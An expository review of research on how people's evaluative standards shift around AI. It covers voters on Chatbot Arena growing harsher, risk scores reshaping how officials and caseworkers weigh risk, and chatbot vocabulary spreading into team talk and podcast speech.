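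Meanwhile, voters' preferences between the two answers held steady. In 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. "Both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month over the same period. (The stronger model's share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.)

In symbols, a voter in Chen and colleagues' threshold model chooses "both are bad" when

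max(q_A, q_B) < r

Here q_A and q_B are the voter's perceived quality of answers A and B, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Suppose q_A is 6 and q_B is 4. If r is 5, the voter chooses A. If r rises to 7, the voter rejects both answers but still thinks A is better.

A higher threshold can change the stronger model's share of the wins. Suppose it wins 67 of 100 votes, and a higher threshold then turns ten votes into "both are bad". If seven of those ten had gone to the stronger model, it keeps 60 of the remaining 90, or two-thirds. If all ten had gone to it, its share falls to 63%. The stable share is therefore a separate finding. It also counts against the idea that voters had become careless, since they would then have picked winners more randomly and pushed the share towards half.

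Individual voters became harsher too. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among the 1,292 who judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, although this estimate is much less precise.

Practice on the site explains only part of the rise. Within the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers. But when the researchers allowed for each person's number of earlier votes, verdicts still grew harsher by 1.50 points a month. First-time voters also had higher standards the later they joined, by 1.25 points a month. If they were otherwise similar to earlier newcomers, they must have acquired those standards outside the site.

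### Adaptation-level theory

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference level that combines all the similar things they have experienced. As those things improve, the reference level rises, and anything that has stayed the same seems worse.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the reference level is a plain average. Someone who has read 100 chatbot answers with an average quality of 5 has a reference level of 5. One answer of quality 9 would raise it only to 5.04, but another 100 answers with an average quality of 7 would raise it to 6. The theory therefore predicts a slow rise, with no jump after a single good answer. The votes fit this prediction, because people were no harsher just after seeing a strong model.

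The theory could also explain the newcomers, who may have used other AI systems before they first voted. It also fits the figures for the whole site, where voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved. By August 2024, a typical model on Chatbot Arena would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet 20.6% of votes across all models, frozen or not, were "both are bad", compared with 19.4% at the start.

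In the colour experiments of Levari and colleagues, people called fewer borderline dots blue when blue dots became more common. Similarly, people on Chatbot Arena accepted fewer middling answers as good answers became more common.

But the data cannot show that better AI caused the higher standards. The average quality of the site's models rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public irritation with AI, could explain the higher standards equally well. The records also do not show which other systems a voter had used. Chen and colleagues propose testing this by having people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

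### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Voters may have asked harder questions over time. The public log omits the text of the questions but records their language, length and several signs of difficulty. Adjusting for these lowers the monthly rise only from 1.71 points to 1.57. For easy questions in English, the monthly rise is 1.30 points.

The best check would be to compare votes on identical questions. The log doesn't allow this, but it does label questions that recur often. For these, the estimated rise is 1.61 points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero. Chen and colleagues also calculated that, under the usual assumption, unrecorded features of questions would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to fully explain the result. That figure falls to 2.7 if questions could explain more of the variation in votes than the assumption allows. Harder questions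 may well have contributed to the rise, but they probably do not account for all of it.

A frozen model can also give different answers if its vendor changes the hidden instructions or length limit. Chen and colleagues found eight models whose answers had stayed about the same length, which makes such changes less likely. Votes on pairs of these models still grew harsher by 1.16 points a month.

The evidence about individual voters has its own weakness, because each "voter" in the log is a network address. If sceptical students at a university replace enthusiastic ones, their shared address will seem to become harsher although nobody has changed their mind. Conversely, a regular voter who switches internet provider will look like a newcomer, which could make newcomers seem harsher than they are.

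Closer reading is harder to rule out, because it lowers q and so has the same effect on the votes as a higher r. But closer readers should also be better at telling the stronger model from the weaker one, and voters did not improve at this in 2024, which is weak evidence for a higher threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest testing the two explanations with answers that have known flaws. Both closer reading and a higher threshold would make voters reject more of the flawed answers, but only a higher threshold would make them reject more of the sound ones too.

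### Using frozen models to correct the figures

A company can remove most of the change from its figures even if nobody knows why verdicts have become harsher. Suppose it wants to know whether its frozen model has got worse. Between March and June, the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 18% to 24% on pairs that include the model, and from 17% to 22% on other frozen pairs. Five of the model's six percentage points are therefore part of a general rise, and the remaining point may be specific to the model.

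Chen and colleagues applied this method to the 18 frozen models with the longest and fullest records. For each model, they estimated the general rise only from pairs that did not include that model. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Tracking each model separately would have suggested that 17 unchanged models were getting worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

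The correction removes everything the pairs have in common, which would include the effect of questions becoming harder for all models. Its success therefore does not prove that the voters changed, but it does show that the harsher verdicts did not come from a separate problem with each of the 17 models.

A complaints team could do something similar by mixing a few saved drafts from last year into the drafts it reviews each month. If the saved drafts start to fail more often, the team has become stricter, and a fall in the pass rate for new drafts may not mean the AI system has got worse.

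If customers really need more from a reply than they did a year ago, the corrected figure will overstate how well the drafts serve them now. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures.

The data end in August 2024, and today's models are far better than any in the log. It is unknown whether standards have risen to match.

### One research idea, rated twice

On Chatbot Arena, the models stayed the same but wrote new answers to new questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the 63 researchers rated the same text twice, so any change in their scores must have come from them or from the circumstances of the rating. But each researcher repeated only one idea, which gives only two ratings to compare.

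The average rise of 0.44 points out of 10 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with several rules for excluding extreme scores. The rise was statistically significant under some rules but not others, and reasonable people could disagree about which rule to use.

Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average rise. If the changes followed a normal curve, about four in ten researchers would have lowered their score and the rest raised it, which looks more like inconsistency than drift.

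The study does not rule out drift. With scores this variable and 63 people, it could reliably detect only average changes of about 0.8 points or more. It could easily have missed a real shift half that size, especially over three weeks.

Any shift would also have been in the opposite direction from the one on Chatbot Arena, since the researchers became slightly more generous. Adaptation-level theory could explain this, because the researchers rated the human-written idea well above the AI-generated ones, and reading several weaker ideas might have lowered their reference level and made the human idea look better. But the quality of the ideas a researcher had just read did not predict the score. Because the theory can explain both harsher and milder verdicts, it also needs independent evidence of what people were comparing against, and neither study has enough.

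The repeated human idea was included partly to test an AI system. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the system to match the researchers' ratings and used it to choose a new set of AI-generated ideas for the second round. The new set scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the human idea, which had not changed, gained 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each researcher's change on that idea, the new set scored 0.16 points lower than the first.

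Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning were temporary, but their figures leave this uncertain. The confidence interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both the original gain of 0.29 and no gain at all. The correction also relies on a single repeated idea per person, and the 0.44 points it removes on average may be due to chance. The study does show how easily a team could mistake a change in its judges for progress in its AI system, since nobody would have had a reason to question the gain without the repeated idea.

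In both studies, the level of people's verdicts was less stable than their order of preference. The researchers gave originality, clarity and the other criteria about the same weight in both rounds, and Arena voters in 2024 kept preferring the same models. If anything, this suggests a threshold shift rather than a reweighting of the criteria.

The studies are also compatible where they seem to differ, because a person's scores can vary by two points from one occasion to the next while their average rises or falls by only a tenth of a point a month. More than a million votes are enough to average out the variation and show the trend. In a team of eight, an employee who scores a saved draft 7 in March and 5 in June was probably just inconsistent. If the whole team's average for several dozen saved drafts falls by two points, its standard has almost certainly changed.

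### When a changed standard is an improvement

Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers, who often revise a marking scheme when they find mistakes they had not foreseen. They also mention courts, where new cases keep testing what a rule means. On this view, changing a standard during grading is a sign of learning. The employee who checked the drafts could hardly have listed everything a reply must contain before she had seen what a reply might leave out. Sticking to her 100-word limit for consistency would have made her judgements worse, though steadier.

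A similar defence applies to the voters on Chatbot Arena. Calling an answer "bad" may always have meant that it was worse than one could reasonably expect. Once better answers are easy to get, it makes sense to reject one that would have been welcome a year earlier.

But a standard can also change with experience without improving. Two EvalGen participants relaxed their rule from all proper nouns to most. They had learned something if the original rule was stricter than the task required, but if the task did need all proper nouns, they had lowered the standard to a level the model could meet. The outputs don't show which happened, because that depends on what the list of names is for.

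One useful test of a new standard is whether it would still make sense if the machine's output had been different. A customer who smells gas needs the emergency number whatever the model writes, so that part of the employee's new definition passes. Her earlier decision to accept 120 words because most drafts were longer fails, because she would have chosen a different limit if the model had written shorter drafts.

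Even when a standard improves, people have already judged some cases by the old one. A teacher who revises the marking scheme halfway through a pile can re-mark the first half, and several EvalGen participants did go back and change their grades. The complaints team can also re-mark its old drafts to make its figures comparable again, but it cannot recall the replies it has already sent.

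## How risk scores change what officials weigh

Most official decisions have more than one aim. A judge who decides whether to hold a defendant before trial has to protect both the public and the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. A risk score puts a number on the danger to the public and leaves the importance of liberty to the judge. Judges may then give more weight to public safety because it has a number, although the law still names both aims. The same could happen in hiring if software scored how long each candidate was likely to stay but not how good they would be at the job.

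### A rule with two weights

Suppose a council lends money for home repairs. Its policy tells staff to weigh the risk that an applicant won't repay against how badly the applicant needs the repair. An employee rates both from 0 to 10 and, in effect, refuses the loan when

w × risk + (1 − w) × (10 − need) > 5

Here w is the weight on risk. At first w is 0.5, so the two aims count equally. The council then buys a tool that displays a risk score for every applicant, and over the next year w rises to 0.7.

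| Applicant | Risk | Need | With w = 0.5 | With w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner with a leaking roof | 7 | 8 | 4.5, approved | 5.5, refused |
| Well-paid couple who want a newer boiler | 3 | 2 | 5.5, refused | 4.5, approved |

The loans now go to different people, although the policy's wording is the same and the council still refuses half of applicants. The refusal rate therefore does not show the change.

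A score can also reverse a decision without changing w. If the employee sees the score and raises their estimate of the pensioner's risk from 7 to 9, the total rises to 5.5 with w still at 0.5, and the employee refuses the loan. The employee has learned something about the pensioner but weighs the two aims as before. Comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot show whether the score changed w or the risk estimate, because both changes end in a refusal.

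### Better predictions or more weight on risk

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate them. Their 2,140 participants were members of the US public, not officials, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About half decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The others decided on government home-improvement loans, meant for people who cannot get an affordable bank loan. The instructions explained the competing aims in each task.

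Some participants saw only a short profile of each defendant or borrower. Others also saw a model's percentage estimate of the risk that the defendant would miss trial or be arrested again, or that the borrower would default. The estimate came with no recommendation.

Within each group, a quarter of the participants predicted risk and the rest made decisions. Green and Chen kept the two jobs apart because asking people for a risk figure would have drawn their attention to risk, even if they had no score. For each defendant or applicant, they used the predictors' average as an estimate of how risky that person seemed to the deciders. They calculated it separately for participants with and without the score, and then fitted this equation:

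ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

Here p is the probability of detention or refusal, risk is the perceived risk in steps of 10 percentage points, and shown is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if they didn't. If the score had changed only participants' predictions of risk, c and d would be zero, because participants would treat two people who seemed equally risky the same way whether or not they saw the score.

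| | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of predictions (maximum 1) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Odds of detention or refusal for each extra 10 points of perceived risk | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 1.8 | × 1.9 |
| Perceived risk at which detention or refusal becomes more likely than not | 46% | 45% | 69% | 52% |

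The last row, which follows from the fitted equation, suggests that the two tasks produced different kinds of change. The pretrial task showed reweighting. The turning point hardly moved, but perceived risk made more difference on either side of it. The score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. The change in the loans task looks more like a threshold shift. Each step of risk counted for about as much as before, but participants refused loans at a lower level of risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

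Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the score had only improved predictions. Loan refusals would have fallen to 14.9%, because applicants were safer than people had assumed. But the score also made participants more cautious about risk. With that change included, refusals came to 23.2%, so the added caution offset the entire benefit of the better predictions.

In the pretrial simulation, the change in decision-making reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Black defendants seemed riskier on average, so they gained less from a rule that was more lenient at low risk and harsher at high risk.

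Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't, and the two groups gave similar accounts of what decision-makers should prioritise.

The size of the loans effect depends on the assumption that the deciders saw the same risk as the predictors. Only the predictors could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score. If the deciders paid less attention to it, they would have continued to think applicants were riskier than the predictors did, and would look more cautious than they were. The nearly constant refusal rate fits this explanation. But the deciders did not ignore the score altogether, because they became more lenient towards applicants whose perceived risk had fallen further. The pretrial result has a different weakness. If the score made participants agree more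 about who was risky, the predictors' average would be a better guide to what each decider believed, and that alone could make risk appear to count for more.

The average session lasted 19 minutes, and nobody made further decisions without the score. The experiment therefore shows a one-time influence on how people weigh risk, but not whether that influence grows or carries over to decisions made without the score. Green and Chen also cite an earlier experiment in which 340 real judges sentenced defendants in hypothetical cases. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. That experiment did not measure how risky the defendants seemed to the judges, so it cannot show whether the weight they gave to risk had changed.

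### What child-welfare teams do with a score

Much of the field evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where several counties have introduced similar scoring tools. Teachers, doctors, neighbours and others report suspected abuse or neglect, and staff must quickly decide whether to send an investigator. The tools give each child a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. They use past records but not the new report.

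In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which covered 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see the risk score. Those teams read the report and the family's history, discussed them and reached a view before looking at the score.

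When the score matched the team's view, they acknowledged it and went on to the next report. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score.

Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children whom the agency later removed. This was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have picked a percentage above which it would investigate, but the transcripts contain no sign that any team did. Staff had to answer yes or no, and they discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

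When staff disagreed with the score, they usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They argued that it relied too much on a family's past, gave too much weight to particular factors such as alcohol, or lacked context, such as that a social worker was already visiting. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

Only two decisions changed, both towards more action after high scores. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but saw the score of 16 and looked again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, a child with a score of 20 already had an open report, and a caseworker asked the colleagues handling it to also investigate the new allegation. Overall, scores were not significantly associated with decisions, although a test on so few reports could easily miss a modest effect.

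Staff did not object to the tool on principle, and some made a game of guessing the score. Their guesses suggest that they had learned roughly how it classified families without adopting its standard. One caseworker knew that a family with 29 earlier reports would score high, though staff also wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records. The teams still treated old reports and present danger as separate matters. They were recorded soon after the tool arrived and knew that researchers would study the recordings, so the transcripts may reveal little about how staff treat a score they have seen every day for five years.

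### The same number of investigations, but different families

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced its tool in August 2016, has a longer record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers 11,802 reports from the 19 months before the tool was introduced and the 17 months after. Staff investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow.

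Staff began investigating more of the reports with the highest scores and fewer of those with low or moderate scores. In the top band, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% and stayed higher than before.

This does not prove that staff gave more weight to risk. They may have judged risk better but given it the same weight as before, and nobody recorded how risky each family seemed to them. The county also required a supervisor's approval to close a report in the top band, which gave staff a reason to investigate regardless of what they thought of the score.

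For a time, a technical fault made the system calculate some inputs wrongly, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their decisions followed the correct score, which they couldn't see, more closely than the displayed one, evidently because they also used the details of the call and the family's records.

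In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial that covered 4,681 children in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams could see the score for randomly chosen families, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those cases. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. A wider index of harm was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, although this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

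Staff did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, and the overall number of investigations did not change, so staff were not simply giving more weight to predicted risk. Grimon and Mills suggest that they considered how much good another investigation would do, as well as the level of risk. A family may score high because the agency has dealt with it many times, and one more visit may achieve little.

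The teams' notes are consistent with this. When the score was available, teams appear to have talked more about who lived in the home and what had recently changed there. The tool had already summarized the family's history, so they could spend less of the meeting looking it up. If this explanation is right, scoring one consideration left staff with more attention for the others, which is the opposite of what happened in the laboratory. The notes are only suggestive, because the trial did not vary what teams discussed.

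The trial could not show whether the tool changed staff members' general idea of a dangerous home. The same staff handled families with and without a score, so they would have applied any new idea to both groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

### Two meanings of "high risk"

A score can also change what "risk" means. The law generally asks child-protection staff whether a child is in danger of serious harm now, whereas the tools predict whether the agency will remove the child within two years. The trial county used examples like these to teach staff the difference:

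| Report | What the law requires | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no earlier reports | Investigate | Low |
| Allegation that does not amount to abuse or neglect, in a family with many earlier reports | Do not investigate | High |

If staff kept calling the second family "high risk" and the first "low risk" when they no longer had the score, they would have changed the meaning of "risk" from present danger to a family's record.

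*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) comes closest to following such a change over time. It analyses about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States, from October 2020 to September 2023. The county introduced its tool in December 2021, but for technical reasons only morning meetings could display the score. Teams with access to the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and sent a larger share of the cases they took on to a less intrusive kind of assessment. These effects were small and faded over time, although staff consulted the score increasingly often.

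Haim and Vaithianathan offer two opposite explanations, that staff had absorbed the tool's predictions or that they had stopped paying attention to them. Either would shrink the difference between mornings and afternoons, since staff signed up for meetings as their schedules allowed and the teams kept changing. If staff had absorbed the predictions, their afternoon decisions would have moved towards the score, which would be carry-over and possibly redefinition. If they had stopped paying attention, their morning decisions would have moved back to where they were before. Researchers would have to track morning and afternoon decisions separately to find out which happened.

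The researchers themselves doubt that staff could have learned the tool's pattern in the time, because each person screened reports only a few times a month. They also mention that the tool may have become less accurate. And the evidence for the fading is thin. The paper reports it without a table of estimates, and describes a before-and-after comparison of morning and afternoon meetings while stating elsewhere that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. (Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so she is not a disinterested observer of tools like this one.)

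The Douglas County transcripts are better evidence about meaning, because they record how staff reasoned. In one meeting, a caseworker said that the team would investigate a child's injury regardless of the family's history, and guessed that the score would have been 1 without that history. Staff then distinguished present danger from past record. Recording the same teams a few years later would show whether they still made that distinction.

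### Judges and police officers

Risk scores seem to have changed little in the criminal courts. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), concludes that tools predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. One analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In the first randomised field trial, the judge's decisions were no more accurate with the tool than without it, though Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores in Virginia influenced sentences less over time, which counts against the idea that judges defer to a score more as they get used to it.

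Pennsylvania judges hardly used the sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Of the 15 judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), only two consulted it regularly, and neither could recall a case in which it had changed what they did. Several judges asked Pruss where on the form to find it.

Some of the judges liked other risk tools, so hostility to algorithms alone does not explain their response to this one. After years of public criticism, the state had stopped showing judges the score. The form now showed only "Additional Information", which suggested ordering a background report on the defendant, or "NA". Judges had settled habits about when to order such reports and saw no reason to change them. About half also worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. The Pennsylvania case is weak evidence about how judges respond to scores, because these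 judges never saw one. It does show that an official tool can exist for years without any chance to change how people apply the law.

A small average effect can hide changes in how judges weigh different factors, and judges resist scores in some cases more than others. Pruss notes that Virginia's tool would have lengthened the sentences of young people, whom it rated as more likely to reoffend, but that judges departed from its advice in these cases, apparently because they still treated youth as a reason for leniency. But judges there also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score, and judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. Uneven overrides can therefore widen a racial gap, as can the greater weight on risk that Green and Chen found.

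Police officers have resisted predictive software for a different reason, according to Sarah Brayne's fieldwork in Los Angeles, which Pruss describes. Officers saw the software as a way for managers to monitor them. Some stalled, and some made the data useless. Such resistance would keep an officer's old priorities in place whether or not the software's priorities were better.

Officials are sometimes right to give risk more weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, in a jurisdiction where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky defendants who faced minor charges and detaining safer ones who faced serious charges. A score that led them to weigh risk more heavily would have brought their decisions closer to the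 law. Child-protection screening and government loans have aims besides reducing risk, so the same change would take those decisions further from the policy.

### Why offices differ from the laboratory

The laboratory participants saw the score next to a profile of about seven facts, most of which the model had already used. Child-protection teams usually had a detailed account of what had just happened to a child, which the tools had not used. In both Colorado counties, teams heard the report before they saw the score, and their members had to agree on a decision. Any of these differences could explain why staff kept to their own view more often than the participants did, but no field study has varied them one at a time.

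Experience may matter most. Green and Chen's participants had never made such decisions, so they had no settled way of weighing risk against liberty or need. Staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have helped the staff catch the tool's errors, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

That question will become more pressing with time because, as Eiermann and colleagues note, child-welfare caseworkers tend not to stay in the job for long. Within a few years, many of the people in a screening meeting may never have judged a report without a score. As experienced staff leave, an agency's idea of "high risk" could move towards what the tool scores as high risk, even if none of those staff changed their minds.

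## How one person's AI use changes a team's shared language

New staff learn what counts as "urgent" partly from the handbook and partly from how their colleagues talk. If those colleagues use an AI system's words in conversation, the system could affect people who never use it. *Spillover* is an effect of one person's AI use on how people later talk and work with each other.

### How people agree on names

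People who keep talking about the same thing soon settle on a name for it and stick to it. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called these agreements *conceptual pacts* in 1996. In their experiments, pairs of people matched picture cards by describing them to each other. When the cards showed several shoes, a pair might settle on "pennyloafer" for one of them. They often kept using that name when later cards showed only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough. Speakers were more likely to go back to the simpler word with a new partner, so their choice of name depended on whom they were talking to as well as on their own habits.

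A pact on what to call something also commits people to a way of looking at it. One member of the complaints team might say "no heating", which draws attention to the customer, while another says "boiler fault", which draws attention to the equipment.

A team of eight contains 28 pairs of people, and each pair can question a name or suggest a better one. If all eight use the same AI system, it gives everyone the same name without the team having to agree on it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, compare this arrangement to a hub with spokes. They simulated a network of speakers who copy their neighbours' words, except for one who never changes. That speaker's word spread much further when the speaker was at a hub than at a random place in the network, and it reached speakers with no direct link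 to the hub. The simulation shows what would follow if people copied words in this way, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### From a chatbot to a conversation

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's words turn up when its user later talks to another person. In the first of two experiments, 97 people on a US university campus, most of them students, used ChatGPT-4o to answer five customer complaints, including one about films that kept buffering. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either warm and empathic or formal and neutral.

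Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which chatbot they had used. The interviewer asked about the task, for example what approach a customer service team should agree on for answering complaints.

For each utterance in the interviews, the researchers counted the words that also appeared in what the participant had seen from their chatbot, then the words that appeared in what a randomly chosen participant had seen from the other chatbot. The first count alone would have proved little, because anyone who has just answered five complaints will say "issue" and "please".

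Suppose someone who used the empathic chatbot says, "I'd say sorry and then fix the issue." Both "sorry" and "issue" might match their own chatbot's words, but only "issue" would match the formal chatbot's. Both chatbots dealt with the same complaints, so words the task calls for should appear in both counts and cancel out, leaving words that belong to one chatbot's style. Thirty-five participants saw "sorry" from the empathic chatbot, but only three saw it from the formal one. For "regarding", the figures were three and 32.

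On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other one. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the researchers ran a *permutation test*, shuffling the two lists 2,000 times. If the chatbot's style had no effect, it would not matter which list was the participant's own. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.0185).

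The effect is small. The two averages imply one extra word in about every five utterances, although Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance.

The comparison could also understate the chatbot's influence, because it subtracts any words that people picked up from both chatbots, and there was no group without a chatbot to show how many those were. It could overstate the influence too, because participants wrote their own prompts and a chatbot tends to reuse its user's words. Some of the overlap may be the chatbot repeating the person, and a further comparison with someone who had used the same chatbot would help to show how much of it is.

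Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the words in advance. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people said they had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

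This effect is much larger, probably because the game made people name things that have two interchangeable names, whereas the interviews let them talk freely. In both experiments, people still used the machine's words after it was gone. But they were tested only minutes later, and neither experiment tested them again on another day.

### When a whole team hears the same voice

In the second experiment by Riedl and colleagues, 69 people in 20 teams of three or four worked on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes. They had to figure out why some treasure chests were cursed. The "octopus" curse, for example, fell on chests whose gems did not touch.

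A voice-only AI "Puzzle Master" gave each team a hint every five to seven minutes. Half of the teams got useful hints, and half got misleading or irrelevant ones. Some teams heard a human-sounding voice and others a robotic one. The hints were recordings, so their wording could not change in response to what a team said.

A team's vocabulary tends to settle down over 40 minutes anyway. To allow for this, the researchers looked at how a team's words changed for the curse the voice had just named. They compared that with the change, over the same few minutes, in its words for curses the voice had not named. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. On average, the share of mentions that used the voice's term rose by 6 percentage points more for the curse it had named. The fitted model gives these changes for the four kinds of team:

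| | Human-sounding voice | Robotic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful hints | +15 points | +6 points |
| Misleading hints | +11 points | −1 point |

Riedl and colleagues say that teams with misleading hints were unaffected by the terms the voice used for the curses, but their estimates support this only for the robotic voice.

The results differed for less important words, such as "gems". Teams with misleading hints moved 11 points towards the voice's word, while teams with useful hints moved 16 points away from it. Riedl and colleagues take this as a sign that people resist a bad adviser's main terms but pick up its incidental ones without noticing. They may be right, but the result comes from only two objects and 20 teams.

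One team adopted the voice's word, while another kept its own. The first team said "diamonds" all seven times it mentioned the gems in the first fifteen minutes. The voice then gave a misleading hint that included the word "gems", and the team said "gems" the next eight times. The second team trusted its voice, which gave useful hints, but kept saying "heart" or "heartbreak" for the curse that the voice called "quadruple bypass". Evidently, a team can keep a term it has already agreed on even when a machine it trusts uses another.

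Teams also discussed a curse more just after the voice had mentioned it, even when the hint was misleading. This is unsurprising, since hints are meant to direct attention, but it may matter more for a team's categories than vocabulary does, because a team may come to give more weight to whatever it talks about most.

The evidence on *shared mental models*, which are a team's common understanding of its task, is weaker. After the puzzle, members rated statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers measured how much teammates' ratings differed. With misleading hints, teammates agreed least when the voice sounded human and most when it sounded robotic. The reported p-value doesn't match the test statistic (F = 5.5 with 3 and 65 degrees of freedom, p = 0.041), because that F value would give a p of about 0.002. The test also treats the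 69 people as independent, although they worked in 20 teams. Similar ratings also don't establish shared language, because two people can rate their team the same way while disagreeing about what a word covers.

The researchers measured social cohesion by counting pronouns. Teams whose AI had a human-sounding voice said "we" often when its hints were useful and rarely when they were misleading. Teams whose AI had a robotic voice and gave misleading hints seemed the most cohesive, perhaps because they united against it. With only five teams of each kind, a few talkative people could have produced much of this pattern.

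Neither experiment tested whether words pass from an AI user to a colleague who does not use AI. The first did not measure whether interviewers picked up the participants' words, and in the second every member heard the voice. So far, only the simulation covers this step, through which one person's habit would spread to the team.

### AI-associated words in everyday speech

If people pass these words on, the words should become more common in speech generally. Unscripted speech is better evidence of this than writing, because a word in a document may have come straight from a chatbot.

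In a later version of their work, with data up to April 2026, Yakura and colleagues examined 824,634 podcast episodes that they had screened for spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and that had followed a similar trend before its release in November 2022. If use of the favoured word then diverged from the comparison, ChatGPT was the likely cause.

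Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates, they found no similar rise.

"Delve" did not stay popular, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below its predicted level in science and technology podcasts. By then people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) offers a theory that fits this pattern, that models change which words people encounter but speakers still choose which to use. If so, a team might stop using the AI words its members notice but keep using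 the others.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used a simpler method and found a moderate rise in words associated with AI. They compared 22.1 million words from 17 science, technology and other conversational podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 such words, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, two of them significantly. Among 87 synonyms, rises and falls were about equal.

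Use of "delve" rose by 47% in the smaller study, but the rise was not statistically significant. The word occurred only about 30 times in the earlier period and 50 in the later one, too few to contradict the larger study.

Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Many of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, and "align" may have spread because people were discussing AI alignment. The podcasts also do not show which speakers used AI, so a speaker could have picked up a word from a chatbot, an article or another guest.

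### A new word for the same thing

A team can adopt the machine's word without interpretation drift. When the puzzle team switched from "diamonds" to "gems", it was still talking about the same objects.

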